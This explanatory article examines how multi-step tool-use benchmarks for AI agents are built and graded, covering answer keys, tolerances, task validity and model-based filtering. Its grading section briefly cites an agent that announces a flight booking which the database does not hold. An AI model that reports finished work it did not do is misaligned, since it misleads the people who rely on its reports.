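# Designing verifiable benchmarks for multi-step tool use by AI agents, and why numeric final answers are favoured

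## What a multi-step tool-use benchmark tests and how it is graded

A benchmark for multi-step tool use is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to a language model together with tools such as web search, a calculator and a code interpreter. A language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return is called an agent. The agent has to work out which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. When it stops, a program or another model decides whether it succeeded. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded, and developers use it to compare models.

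A benchmark designer has to write the tasks and choose what to check at the end. That choice is difficult because two agents can reach the same correct result by different routes and word it differently, and an agent can also reach it by luck.

### The agent loop and dependent tool calls

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that became the standard pattern for tool-using agents. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then an action, which is a request to a tool. Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before its next thought. A thought runs no tool and only adds to the context in which the model picks its next action. The paper's Wikipedia experiments allowed three actions. "Search" fetched the first sentences of a page, "lookup" found the next sentence containing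 a given string, and "finish" ended the task and submitted an answer. Later systems have far more tools but keep the pattern. One request with its inputs is a tool call, and the full record of thoughts, calls and outputs on one task is a trajectory.

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, print a trajectory that shows the loop at work. The question asks for Japan's population ten years on, given its birth rate, death rate and population in 2023 and assuming that nobody enters or leaves the country. The corrected trajectory has three tool calls before the agent submits its answer:

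1. A Google search for the 2023 birth rate. The top result happens to contain both rates: 6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people.
2. A Google search for the 2023 population, which returns 124.62 million.
3. A short Python program, which turns the two rates into a yearly change of −0.0051 and compounds it over ten years: 124,620,000 × (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰ ≈ 118,408,275.

The Python call depends on both searches because the program needs the figures they return. The searches do not depend on each other, so the agent could run them in either order. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*, the leaderboard page for the same benchmark, similarly defines dependent tool calling as a task in which the agent must call several tools in sequence and use the output of one to form the input of a later one.

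Human annotators had to repair this trajectory, and their repairs show how dependence between steps makes the task harder. The model's first plan put the calculation before the search for the numbers it needed. Later, with the right figures already in its context, the model wrote a program that used a population of 124,352,000 and a growth rate of plus 0.0012. Python ran the program without an error and returned about 125.9 million, which meant that Japan's population grew instead of shrinking. A test of isolated tool calls would have missed the mistake, because the model chose a sensible tool and wrote valid code. Multi-step benchmarks are meant to test what failed here, which was carrying the right figures from one call to the next.

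### What a grader can look at

The grader is the program or model that decides whether a run counts as a success. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the announcement would pass that run, while one that queries the database would fail it.

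A benchmark can grade an agent's run in four ways. The first is to compare the agent's final answer with an answer key, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The second is a state check, which compares the database or files the agent leaves behind with a required end state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this method, which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench adopted, and points out that it allows many different trajectories to be correct. The third is a step check, which marks individual thoughts and tool calls in the trajectory as right or wrong. The fourth, used for open-ended work, is to score the run against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *MyPCBench* (2026), for example, a model reads the whole trajectory once for each criterion and returns success or failure.

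A single task can combine any of these options. Anthropic gives the example of a refund task in which one grader checks that the database shows the refund as processed, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity first, and a third scores the agent's tone.

The simplest way to grade a final answer is exact match, in which a program cleans up the agent's answer and the key, for instance by putting both in lower case, and tests whether they are identical. For numbers, designers usually add a tolerance, the largest difference from the key at which an answer still counts as correct. The main alternative is a model judge, a language model that does the grading. Anthropic's guide compares the two methods. Code is fast, cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects valid answers in a form its author did not foresee. A model judge can handle varied wording, but its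 verdicts can change between runs, and someone has to check them against human judgment.

### False fails, false passes and two kinds of validity

A false fail is a correct result that the grader marks wrong. In the Japan task, the model first submitted its answer with commas, as 118,408,275, and the annotators marked that step as incorrect and rewrote the number without them. A program that compared the two versions as plain text would fail the agent even though the number is the same.

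The same task can also produce a false pass, in which the grader marks a wrong or unearned result correct. Nath and colleagues instruct their model judge to accept a number within 10% of the key. The faulty program's 125.9 million is 6.3% too high, and Japan's 2023 population, with no projection applied, is 5.2% too high. A judge that followed these instructions would therefore pass an agent that made one search and skipped the arithmetic. The tolerance is reasonable for figures that differ between websites, but too wide for a quantity that moves by about 5% in ten years.

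"Unearned" in the definition covers right answers that the agent reached in a bad way. Yao and colleagues found both errors when they read samples of runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Exact match had already sorted the runs into successes and failures. Among the ReAct agent's failures, 29% were right answers whose wording did not match the key. Among its successes, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for the same model reasoning without tools. The samples were small, at 50 runs per group, and the model is long out of date, but both errors occurred even on a fairly simple benchmark.

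Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the most useful account of where such errors come from. They drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks and on earlier reports of faults, which by their estimate can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Their account has a simple structure:

the agent has the target ability ⇔ the agent succeeds at the task ⇔ the grader reports success

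A benchmark needs both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader marks an attempt as successful if and only if the agent actually solved the task.

An agent can complete a task without the ability being tested if the task has a shortcut. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, the correct outputs stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. An agent that has the ability can also fail because something unrelated makes the task impossible. WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, ran its own websites with a limit on requests, and the limit kept agents from finishing. Even when the task itself is sound, the grading can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs in real software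 and grades each fix by running tests, but some tests miss important cases, so a wrong fix can pass.

τ-bench supplies a case that is easy to misread. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose: a customer wants to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns an empty response to everything passes these tasks. It is tempting to blame the grader, but the required end state is an unchanged database, and the database is indeed unchanged. Zhu and colleagues file the problem under task validity, because an agent that cannot read the ticket rules still meets the condition for success.

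Asking for a number makes grading more reliable, since a program can compare two numbers with little room for dispute. It does much less to ensure that a correct answer reflects the intended work. If an agent can find the number on a web page, it can pass without doing that work, however precisely the answer is graded.

### From preferred runs to verified answers

In 2023, benchmark designers had no common grading method. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes several. API-Bank, with 53 tools, scored the accuracy of the agent's tool calls, and scored its replies by ROUGE-L, a measure of how far a text overlaps with a reference text. ToolQA graded only whether the agent's answer was correct.

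In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the ToolBench benchmark from 16,464 real APIs on a commercial marketplace. They thought it infeasible to write down one correct solution path per task, because the services behind the APIs change over time and a task can have endlessly many valid paths. They used ChatGPT to grade the runs instead. The pass rate was the share of runs that ChatGPT rated as passing, and the win rate was the share of comparisons in which it rated an agent's run above a reference agent's run on the same task.

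Neither the pass rate nor the win rate counts correct answers. An agent that tried all its tools, got nothing useful and gave up still passed. For the win rate, a passing run automatically beat a failing one and the judge compared the remaining pairs, so an agent could win with a failed run if the judge preferred it to another failed run. The judge's criteria included the richness of the answer, the number of tools explored and the avoidance of redundant calls. Qin and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% on wins. They were also somewhat surprised to find that human experts often disagreed about which of two runs was better, which limits what agreement with humans can prove. A year later, *StableToolBench* (2024) kept only tasks that more than two models had judged solvable and replaced the judge with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo,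 citing the older model's limitations.

A win rate ranks agents, but it depends on the judge and the reference agent, and it doesn't measure how many tasks an agent got right. Nath and colleagues object that both win rates and state checks lack the rigour of final answers that humans have verified. The objection is strong against win rates but weaker against state checks, since a required end state is itself a kind of answer key and designers can verify it in the same way. The field did not settle on final answers alone, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from testing single calls, to testing whole tasks with fixed answers, to testing agents in environments that change as they act.

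ToolComp belongs to the middle of that progression. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Models drafted its 485 prompts, and people edited them. The Enterprise subset has 287 prompts and 11 tools, including weather records, stock prices, Wikipedia, a calculator and the computation service Wolfram Alpha. The Chat subset has 198 prompts and only two tools, Google Search and Python. About 85% of the prompts need at least three tool calls, and about a fifth need seven or more. GAIA, a benchmark from 2023, already had verified answers to multi-step questions, but many of its tasks also require an agent to handle images or unusual file types. ToolComp uses only text and adds 1,731 human labels on individual steps. The best of the 16 models in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 61.83% of the final answers right.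 Scale AI has since moved the benchmark to its list of legacy leaderboards.

The benchmark's design remains more useful than its scores. Nath and colleagues wanted every prompt to require a chain of dependent tool calls and to have a final answer that a program could verify. They mostly asked for numbers, even where the agent has to handle names and other text along the way, because numbers are easier to verify without ambiguity.

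## How a task is written to have one checkable answer

A program can grade a numeric answer reliably only if the task has a single right number. Designers try to ensure this in two main ways. For ToolComp, models drafted the questions and people edited them until they judged that each had only one answer. Other benchmarks generate their tasks with a program that computes the answer first and leaves the wording of the question until last.

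### Writing the question first

Nath and colleagues began by writing example prompts by hand. Each came with a "process", a paragraph of reasoning that explained how the writer had arrived at the prompt and why it had one answer. They then built the benchmark in five stages:

1. **Generation.** A language model received a random selection of the examples and a random set of tools, and wrote new prompts. Its instructions asked for a couple of sentences that required every tool in the set, in a dependent chain. The prompt had to have one concrete answer that exact match could check, and it could neither contain that answer nor name the tools.
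2. **Filtering.** The authors labelled prompts as good, too simple or nonsensical, and gave a reason each time. GPT-4 Turbo used these labelled cases to sort further prompts, and the authors reviewed its verdicts and added more cases. After three rounds they found only minor mistakes in what remained.
3. **Editing.** Annotators fixed prompts that were unclear, ambiguous or too easy. Their instructions allowed only one possible correct answer and required at least two tool calls.
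4. **Labelling.** FireFunction-V1, an open model for tool use, planned each task and worked through it in the ReAct loop. Annotators with the same tools marked the plan, and then the thought, the action and the action's input at every step. A step counted as correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer. The annotator rewrote anything incorrect and the model carried on from the repaired version. The answer at the end of this run became the key.
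5. **Re-checking.** The authors inspected every example, redid the faulty ones and reviewed the whole set again with three trusted annotators. Finally they ran GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on the benchmark. Wherever all four answers differed from the key, they repeated the refinement.

Labelling gives good evidence that a prompt can be solved, because an annotator has followed one route to the end, but weaker evidence that no other answer exists. An annotator who accepts the first plausible population figure for a country may never learn that another website has a different one. The obvious test is to give the finished prompt to a second person who has not seen the key and compare the two answers. Nath and colleagues describe reviews of finished examples, but no independent second attempt.

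The four-model comparison partly fills that gap. It can find wrong keys with little effort, since models from three developers are unlikely to all fail on an easy prompt. However, it only flagged an item when every model disagreed with the key. If one model misread a prompt in the same way as the annotator, the item stayed as it was, even if the other three models were right. An ambiguous prompt also went unflagged if any model happened to choose the annotator's reading. This last round of repairs went to items that the four models had failed, and those models were among the 16 that the benchmark later ranked. That does no harm when a repair corrects a wrong key, but it might help the four models slightly on items where the right answer is debatable.

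### A regression with more than one answer

Nath and colleagues print one of their handwritten examples with its reasoning. A user wants to know whether eating meat is correlated with heart problems. The agent has to find annual meat consumption in kilograms per person and heart attacks per person for every country. It then fits a straight line that predicts the heart attack rate from meat consumption, and returns Pearson's correlation and the slope of the line.

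According to the written reasoning, the task has only one possible answer. Stating the units standardises the data the agent has to collect, and linear regression is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same line. An exact string match should therefore be enough to check the result.

The second step of the argument is sound. Write xᵢ for meat consumption in country i, yᵢ for its heart attack rate, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages across countries. Then:

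slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

correlation = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The prompt doesn't specify the pairs of x and y that determine both results. It gives no year, source or list of countries. A heart attack rate could count only deaths or all attacks, and it may or may not adjust for the age of the population. "Every country" leaves the agent to decide what to do about territories, and about countries with a figure for meat but none for heart attacks. Two careful agents could make different choices, run the regression correctly and return different numbers.

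Stating the units also helps less than assumed in the reasoning, because it removes ambiguity from only one of the two numbers that the prompt asks for. The slope would be 100,000 times as large if the rate were per 100,000 people, but the correlation would be the same because the units cancel out of the formula.

The choice of countries can change the answer a lot. In an example with invented figures, four countries eat 20, 40, 60 and 80 kg of meat per person and have heart attack rates of 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003, which gives a correlation of 0.95 and a slope of 0.00003. Adding a fifth country, with 100 kg and a rate of 0.001, cuts the correlation to 0.19 and the slope to 0.000005. One country would matter far less among 150, but two sources could differ in dozens of countries and in the figures for all of them. Both slopes round to 0.0000 at four decimal places, so an agent that used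 the wrong countries could still match a rounded answer key.

So the conclusion does not follow. A deterministic method gives one answer per dataset, and this prompt allows many datasets.

This prompt was an example for the generator to imitate, and editors could correct the prompts it produced. The question about Japan's population, for instance, specifies 2023 figures and rules out migration. But in the example's reasoning, specifying units is enough, so editors had to notice when a year or source was missing.

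### Computing the answer first

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Agent Race*, reverse the order. Their program builds a hidden route through Wikipedia pages and tools, runs the route to get the answer, and only then produces the question. The agent receives a starting page, a set of clues and 19 tools, and has to return a single digit. The authors generated 1,400 of these tasks in eight steps:

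1. **Crawl.** The program starts from a random page among the 100,000 most viewed on English Wikipedia, follows its links and stores what it finds.
2. **Plan.** GPT-4o plans a themed route and notes which fact to take from each page.
3. **Build.** The program turns the plan into concrete stops. Some take a fact from a page. Others run a chain of one to three tools, such as finding a town's coordinates and then its elevation, or transform an earlier value, for instance into the next prime number.
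4. **Test.** It tries every tool chain on the live services and drops the ones that fail.
5. **Link.** It connects each stop to the next by a hyperlink, a search or a tool call.
6. **Branch.** In 600 of the tasks, it adds points where the route splits and rejoins. A place name might feed one chain that finds its elevation and another that counts nearby attractions, and a later stop combines the two results.
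7. **Execute.** It runs the whole route in order of dependence, records each value and reduces the result to one digit, for example by taking the remainder after division by ten.
8. **Word.** GPT-4o turns the route into clues that avoid page titles and tool names. The program accepts them only if they match the route with a score of at least 0.7 and imply the same digit.

With this order, every task comes with at least one working solution, and nobody has to do the arithmetic by hand. But the run that proves a task solvable follows the hidden plan, so it doesn't show that an agent with only the clues could find the route. The final check has to establish that, but it accepts an imperfect match, and no human tries the task.

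Generating the answer key by running the solution steps also carries any factual error into the key. Kim and colleagues introduce their approach with a question about the difference in elevation between the birthplaces of Apple's founders. Their worked answer subtracts San Francisco's 16 metres from Green Bay's 177 to get 161. The subtraction is correct, but none of Apple's three founders was born in Green Bay. Steve Jobs was born in San Francisco, Steve Wozniak in San Jose and Ronald Wayne in Cleveland. The question is an illustration from the paper's introduction, not a benchmark item, but a program that executed the worked answer would store 161 as verified.

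Reducing a whole-number result to a single digit makes the answer sensitive to small changes in what the tools return, unless the program rounds the number coarsely first. For example, 161 leaves a remainder of 1 and 162 leaves a remainder of 2, so a difference of one metre is enough to change the answer. Kim and colleagues argue, however, that the reduction absorbs such changes.

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no facts from the web. Its 270 puzzles are escape rooms in which the agent uses unfamiliar tools to unlock an exit. The tools multiply large numbers, decrypt text or find the shortest path through a network, for example. Each tool has typed inputs and outputs, so the puzzle generator can determine which output can serve as which input.

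The generator builds the dependency graph backwards. It picks the final tool and lists the inputs that tool needs. For each input, it either connects a tool already in the graph or adds a new one and puts that tool's inputs on the list. The chance that it tries to reuse an existing tool rises from about 30% to 60% as the graph fills up. It rejects any connection that would create a loop, and it discards graphs that duplicate earlier ones. Growth stops when the graph reaches its target size, which ranges from 5 to 25 tools and items.

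Running the graph forwards then produces the answer. A language model supplies starting values of the right form, such as an encryption key of the correct length. The program runs each tool once its inputs are ready, and the last output is the answer. A model writes the story and the hints only after this. Since the starting values are invented and the tools are deterministic, no outside source can contradict the answer.

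Building a task backwards also puts every tool on a path to the final answer, whereas a task built forwards can include tools whose outputs are never used. A tool on such a path may still have no effect on the answer, as in a ten-tool puzzle that Guo and colleagues print with its solution. The last tool raises a base to a power, divides by a third number and returns the remainder. The base comes from a tool that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which in this case is 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the answer is 1 for any power and any divisor above 1. Four of the ten tools feed only the power and the divisor, so an agent that noticed this could skip all four.

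This puzzle's answer key is unique and correct, so the grading is sound. The task is less valid, though, because an agent can succeed without doing part of the work the puzzle is meant to require. A generator could catch such cases by changing each starting value in turn and rejecting any puzzle in which one of those values never affects the answer.

Guo and colleagues also had people play the puzzles under the same conditions as the agents. The players saw what an agent sees and not the hidden graph, so their results are the best available evidence that the hints are sufficient. They report that each puzzle was solved by at least one person. However, their human baseline allowed one attempt per puzzle, and its success rates imply that people solved 240 of the 270, so the claim holds only if people solved the other 30 in further attempts.

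### What filtering by models removes

Human checking is expensive, and designers increasingly use models to decide which tasks to keep. This filtering changes the difficulty of the tasks as well as their quality.

Nath and colleagues needed far more prompts for a training experiment than annotators could edit, so they generated about 75,000 and replaced the editing stage with a test of agreement. They kept a prompt only if four models, from the same families as in the benchmark's re-check, all reached the same final answer. They found this agreement to be a good proxy for sensible, unambiguous prompts.

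The reasoning is plausible, because a prompt with several valid readings will tend to make the models disagree. But the filter also removes clear prompts that are hard. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, each model finds it independently with probability p, and wrong answers never coincide. All four models then agree with probability p⁴. A prompt that each model solves 90% of the time passes the filter 66% of the time, while one that each solves half the time passes 6% of the time. Real models make correlated mistakes, so the filter removes fewer hard prompts than this calculation implies, but it also passes a prompt with a wrong answer if all four misread it in the same way. The filter suits training data, where clean examples are useful even if they are fairly easy. As the only filter on a benchmark, it would leave mostly tasks that existing models can do.

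Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, instead filtered out easy tasks. Their benchmark, SciAgentBench, tests the use of specialist tools in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. They collected about 5,000 candidate tasks from five existing benchmarks, had four leading models attempt each one, and discarded every task with average accuracy above 50%. They ran the remaining tasks in their software environment and kept only those that produced a complete, valid record of a solution. Experts then confirmed that the tasks needed several steps of reasoning. This left 259 tasks, about 5% of the candidates.

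The accuracy threshold removes tasks that models score well on, including any they can answer from memory. It keeps tasks with a wrong answer key, because models score badly on them. Faulty tasks therefore become a larger share of the remaining tasks. If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks have a wrong key that no model ever matches, and models do well on 80% of the 950 sound tasks, the threshold leaves 190 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty tasks rises from 5% to 21%.

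Requiring a recorded solution for each task removes tasks that the available tools cannot solve. If the recorded solution must also match the answer key, the requirement removes most tasks with a wrong key. It cannot show that the wording allows only one answer, because a run can succeed even when the task could be read in other ways. If a model produces the recorded solutions, the requirement also removes sound tasks that the model cannot solve.

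Filtering also affects what a score means. GPT-5, the best model that Shen and colleagues tested, solved 41.3% of the tasks with tools. Four other attempts had already shown those tasks to be difficult, and GPT-5 would presumably have done better on the original 5,000. A model that took part in the filtering is also at a disadvantage, since the designers discarded tasks partly because it had solved them. ToolComp's re-check avoids most of these distortions because the models' disagreement led people to look at a task again, and the designers could then repair the task and keep it.

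### Wording that leaves one answer

Most ambiguity in a numeric task comes from a few omissions, and a designer can close each of them with a few words.

A question can state the unit of its answer or rely on a default. Nath and colleagues told the model to use degrees Celsius, US dollars, metres and angles in degrees when a prompt named no unit. Such defaults work only if the rest of the instructions follow them, but the same instructions illustrate the answer format with a temperature of 78 for San Francisco, which is plausible in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius. Kim and colleagues instead have every tool return values in a fixed unit and make any conversion a separate step.

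**Date.** "Japan's population in 2023" has a more stable answer than "Japan's population". This matters especially in ToolComp, whose instructions include the current date and call for information accurate up to that moment. The correct answer to an undated question can therefore change after the annotator has recorded the reference answer.

Where publishers define or measure a quantity differently, the question has to name the publisher and preferably the table. It should also specify which cases to include, such as all countries that appear in both of the tables used.

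**Rounding.** The question should state how many decimal places or significant figures to give, and the precision has to suit the size of the number, as with the slope of 0.00003.

If an answer is a list, the task needs to specify whether order matters. Nath and colleagues had the model put lists with a required order in double curly brackets and other lists in square brackets. According to Scale AI, the matching program compares ordered lists as they are, but sorts unordered lists and removes duplicates before comparing them. A question that asks for the champions of the last five seasons should therefore specify the order, because an agent that omits a repeat winner could pass if the list is treated as unordered.

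**Output format.** Nath and colleagues asked for only the final answer, with its parts in the order the question mentions them and dates written as year, month and day. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search a company's systems for hidden facts, has the agent return a JSON object, a standard format that labels every value. The labels are in the question, so the grader does not have to work out which part of a reply answers which part of the question.

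With these devices, the meat prompt could read as follows:

> Use table A for meat consumption in 2019, in kilograms per person, and table B for new heart attacks in 2019, per 100,000 people and adjusted for age. Include every country that has a figure in both tables. Fit a straight line that predicts the heart attack rate from meat consumption. Return a list with Pearson's correlation to two decimal places, followed by the slope to three significant figures.

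Two agents that follow these instructions should get the same numbers if tables A and B are real, named tables that their publishers do not revise. The revised prompt is also easier, because the agent no longer has to find a suitable source, judge whether two definitions are compatible or decide what to do about missing countries. A researcher would count all three as part of the job.

Generated tasks face the same trade-off. When Shen and colleagues have a model write training questions from recorded runs, they replace intermediate results with vague descriptions that give some context without revealing the exact value. A turbidity reading of 47.3, for example, becomes "slightly cloudy". Kim and colleagues found that their own clues revealed too much. On the branching tasks, 14% to 21% of runs ended with the right digit although the agent had visited fewer than 30% of the required pages,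 often because it could infer a tool's input directly from a clue. They suggest vaguer clues for future versions, but warn that these could leave some puzzles too ambiguous to solve.

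## How tasks combine retrieval, arithmetic and specialist knowledge

Most of these tasks combine retrieval, arithmetic and specialist knowledge. The agent retrieves facts that a model may not remember reliably, such as a share price on a given day, uses specialist knowledge to decide which fact or formula applies, and calculates one result. In the question about Japan's population, the agent retrieves two rates and a population and does the arithmetic in Python. It needs only a little specialist knowledge, namely that without migration the yearly change is births minus deaths, and that the change compounds.

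The simplest mixture is two facts and a calculation. Kim, Paranjape and colleagues (2024), in *Husky*, used it for HuskyQA, an early benchmark with 292 test questions. One of them supposes a map on which 1 inch represents 100 square miles, and asks how many square inches larger Texas will be than Washington. The agent has to look up both areas, 268,597 and 71,362 square miles, and then calculate:

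(268,597 − 71,362) / 100 = 1,972.35, or 1,972 to the nearest integer

The arithmetic is at school level, but the question needs more specialist knowledge than it seems to. Both figures are total areas, which include lakes and coastal waters. With land areas, the answer is about 1,950. The scale also matches a length in inches to an area in square miles, so the agent has to guess that one square inch stands for 100 square miles. If it reads the scale as one inch to 100 miles, each square inch covers 10,000 square miles and the answer is 20. An agent could reach any of these answers with correct arithmetic.

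### The birthplaces of Apple's founders

A longer example is the question about the birthplaces of Apple's founders from The Amazing Agent Race, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues. They answer it in seven steps, which use retrieval, arithmetic and specialist knowledge as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens Wikipedia's page on Apple | Retrieval |
| 2 | Extracts the founders' names | Retrieval, and knowing who counts as a founder |
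| 3 | Follows links to their biographies | Retrieval |
| 4 | Finds the birthplaces, San Francisco and Green Bay | Retrieval |
| 5 | Looks up the coordinates, (37.77, −122.42) and (44.51, −88.01) | Retrieval, and knowing that latitude comes first |
| 6 | Looks up the elevations, 16 m and 177 m | Retrieval, and accepting one point as the elevation of a whole city |
| 7 | Subtracts to get 161 m | Arithmetic |

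Step 2 leaves out Ronald Wayne, and step 4 gives the wrong birthplace for Steve Wozniak. Wozniak was born in San Jose, which is at about 25 metres, so the elevations of his birthplace and Steve Jobs's differ by about 9 metres. Including Wayne makes the question incomplete, because three birthplaces have three differences. If the question means the highest minus the lowest, the answer is roughly 180 metres, because Wayne's birthplace, Cleveland, is at about 200 metres.

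None of this is visible in the figure of 161 metres, because every step after the fourth was correct given its input. A benchmark that used 161 as its answer key would fail every agent that found the right birthplaces and pass an agent that repeated the mistake.

Some upstream errors are much easier to notice than others. Kim and colleagues warn that swapping latitude and longitude also ruins the answer, but swapping San Francisco's coordinates gives a latitude of −122, which does not exist, so the elevation tool should return an error. Swapping Green Bay's gives a point in Antarctica. A wrong birthplace is another American city with an ordinary elevation, so it is valid input for every tool in the chain.

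### What ToolComp's tools supply

Eight of ToolComp's 11 tools retrieve information: the date, current weather, past weather, Wikipedia pages, Google results, intraday share prices, daily share prices, and companies' ticker symbols. The calculator and Python compute, and Wolfram Alpha can do both. Dependent calls are almost unavoidable in questions about shares, since an agent that doesn't know a company's symbol has to find it before requesting a price.

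Nath and colleagues chose these tools to cover uses from looking up facts to helping with finance. They also wanted some overlap between tools, so that a task could have several valid routes, and they wanted the tools to be general enough for a model to use without specialist knowledge. Any need for specialist knowledge therefore comes from the question, for example when the agent has to know what Pearson's correlation is. Roughly 65% of the prompts need a medium-length chain of three to six tool calls.

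All 16 models in the original paper scored higher on the Enterprise prompts, where they had all 11 tools, than on the Chat prompts, where they had only Google Search and Python. The averages were 50.5% and 41.1%. A plausible reason is that a weather or share-price tool returns the requested figure directly, while an agent with only a search engine has to find it among the results. But the two subsets contain different questions, so the Chat questions may be harder. Running the same prompts with both sets of tools would show whether the tools affect the scores.

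### Rules that decide which figure counts

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) puts much more weight on specialist knowledge. Its more than 450 data-analysis tasks come from questions asked by staff at Adyen, a payments company. The agent works in Python with a table of over 138,000 anonymised payments, more than 1,000 fee rules and a manual that explains how the fees work. Retrieval here means finding the right file and passage.

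One task asks which fees applied to a shop called Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the manual, looked up the shop's account type and business category, and found its 37 payments from that day. It matched them against the fee rules and returned 32 fee numbers in the required format. The list was too long because some fees apply only to shops with a certain monthly fraud rate or payment volume, and the agent did not compute those figures to rule out fees. The agent also looked up the shop's capture delay, another condition in the fee rules, but its program never checked it.

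The agent had loaded the manual containing the missing condition several steps earlier but failed to apply it. Egg and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Agents were good at following formulas that the manual stated outright, but much more likely to miss rules whose consequences it left implicit.

In early 2025 the best model on the hard tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 14.55% of them, compared with 76.39% of the easy tasks, which mostly need a single table. The models are long out of date, and the scores also need care because the 378 hard tasks are variations on only 23 core questions, with a different month, shop or threshold each time. The variations should make lucky guesses and memorised answers less useful, as Egg and colleagues intended, but they add few new rules. Each core question has about 16 versions on average, so an agent that misunderstands one rule can fail every version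 of a question. The 55 hard tasks that o4-mini solved are equivalent to between three and four core questions.

DABstep accepts numbers, short strings and lists as answers. Its scoring program first puts the answer and the key in lower case and trims the spaces. It then applies a different rule to each type:

- For numbers, it ignores currency symbols and thousands separators and allows a small tolerance.
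- For lists, it normally ignores order, requires the same number of items and compares them one by one.
- For other text, it removes punctuation and accepts either an exact match or a similarity above 0.95, which forgives small typing errors.

The written description gives a numeric tolerance of 0.0001 as an example, but the pseudocode uses 0.01. The difference matters for small quantities. If the tolerance is absolute, a program using 0.01 would accept a fraud rate of 0.085 when the correct answer is 0.080, an error of about 6%. The list rule is stricter. The agent's list of 32 fees for the cookbook shop scores zero, the same as an empty list, even though the agent had got most of the way to the answer.

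### Specialist tools in the sciences

SciAgentBench builds specialist knowledge into both its tools and its questions. Of its 259 tasks, 109 are in physics, 81 in chemistry, 37 in materials science and 32 in the life sciences. Shen and colleagues provide 1,780 tools, many built on established scientific software, and an agent has to know which calculation a problem requires before it can pick one. About 65% of the tasks include images such as molecular structures or spectra.

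Each task consists of several sub-questions, and the agent succeeds only if it answers all of them correctly. There are 1,134 sub-questions, a little over four per task. If GPT-5 were equally likely to answer each one correctly, independently of the others, its 41.3% success rate on tasks would mean it answers about 82% of sub-questions correctly. Longer tasks are harder because they give the agent more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of the tasks with up to three steps and 34.6% of those with eight or more.

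Shen and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a task about finding a rod-shaped molecule to fit a binding pocket. The agent has four candidates and a formula to minimise:

S = 100 × asphericity + 10 × eccentricity

The agent converts the compounds' names into a standard notation for molecules and requests their three-dimensional properties. The request fails because a parameter is missing, and the agent corrects it. The agent then picks acenaphthylene, with a score of 25.94 + 8.96 = 34.9.

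A chemist might question the formula because both measures are low for round molecules and high for elongated ones, so the least rod-like candidate gets the smallest score. The task as printed may leave out a reason for this, but the agent doesn't need one. Choosing a suitable measure of shape would have been the specialist part of the problem, but the question already specifies the formula. This makes the answer of 34.9 easy to check, though checking it verifies only the calculation.

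### Chains and branching graphs

Tasks can also differ in how their steps connect. In a chain, each step uses the output of the one before it. In a branching graph, one output can feed several later steps, and a later step can combine several outputs. Researchers call this a directed acyclic graph because the arrows between steps never form a loop.

Kim and colleagues examined six benchmarks and found that most tasks in each were simple chains. The share was 100% for ToolBench, ToolHop and GAIA, 94% for TaskBench, 62% for T-Eval and 55% for NESTFUL. The average number of steps per task ranged from 1.7 to about 5, depending on the benchmark. The researchers conclude that existing tests rarely check whether an agent can split a problem into branches and join the results.

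The GAIA result is weak evidence because the benchmark's creators did not record which steps depended on which. Kim and colleagues took the step counts that annotators reported for 165 questions and assumed that the steps in each question formed a chain. Their comparison also lists The Amazing Agent Race as 0% chains, which is true only of its 600 branching tasks. The other 800 are linear by design, so chains make up 57% of all 1,400 tasks, close to the figure for NESTFUL.

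Some of the reported linearity may also come from how designers recorded their solutions. Kim and colleagues introduce branching by adding a request for the driving distance between the two birthplaces, but the original question already branches. Apple's page leads to two biographies, each with its own birthplace, coordinates and elevation, and the subtraction combines the two elevations. The questions about Texas and Japan branch in the same way on a smaller scale. An agent usually makes its calls one after another, so a recorded solution can look like a chain even when the dependencies branch.

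*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that agents often fail by constructing the wrong dependencies, and recommends treating long tasks as reasoning over a graph. Length alone also has a large effect. If every step is necessary and an agent completes each one correctly 95% of the time, it finishes a 15-step task 46% of the time and a 22-step task 32% of the time, whether or not the task branches. Branching makes a task harder only if the agent loses a value along the way or combines the wrong values.

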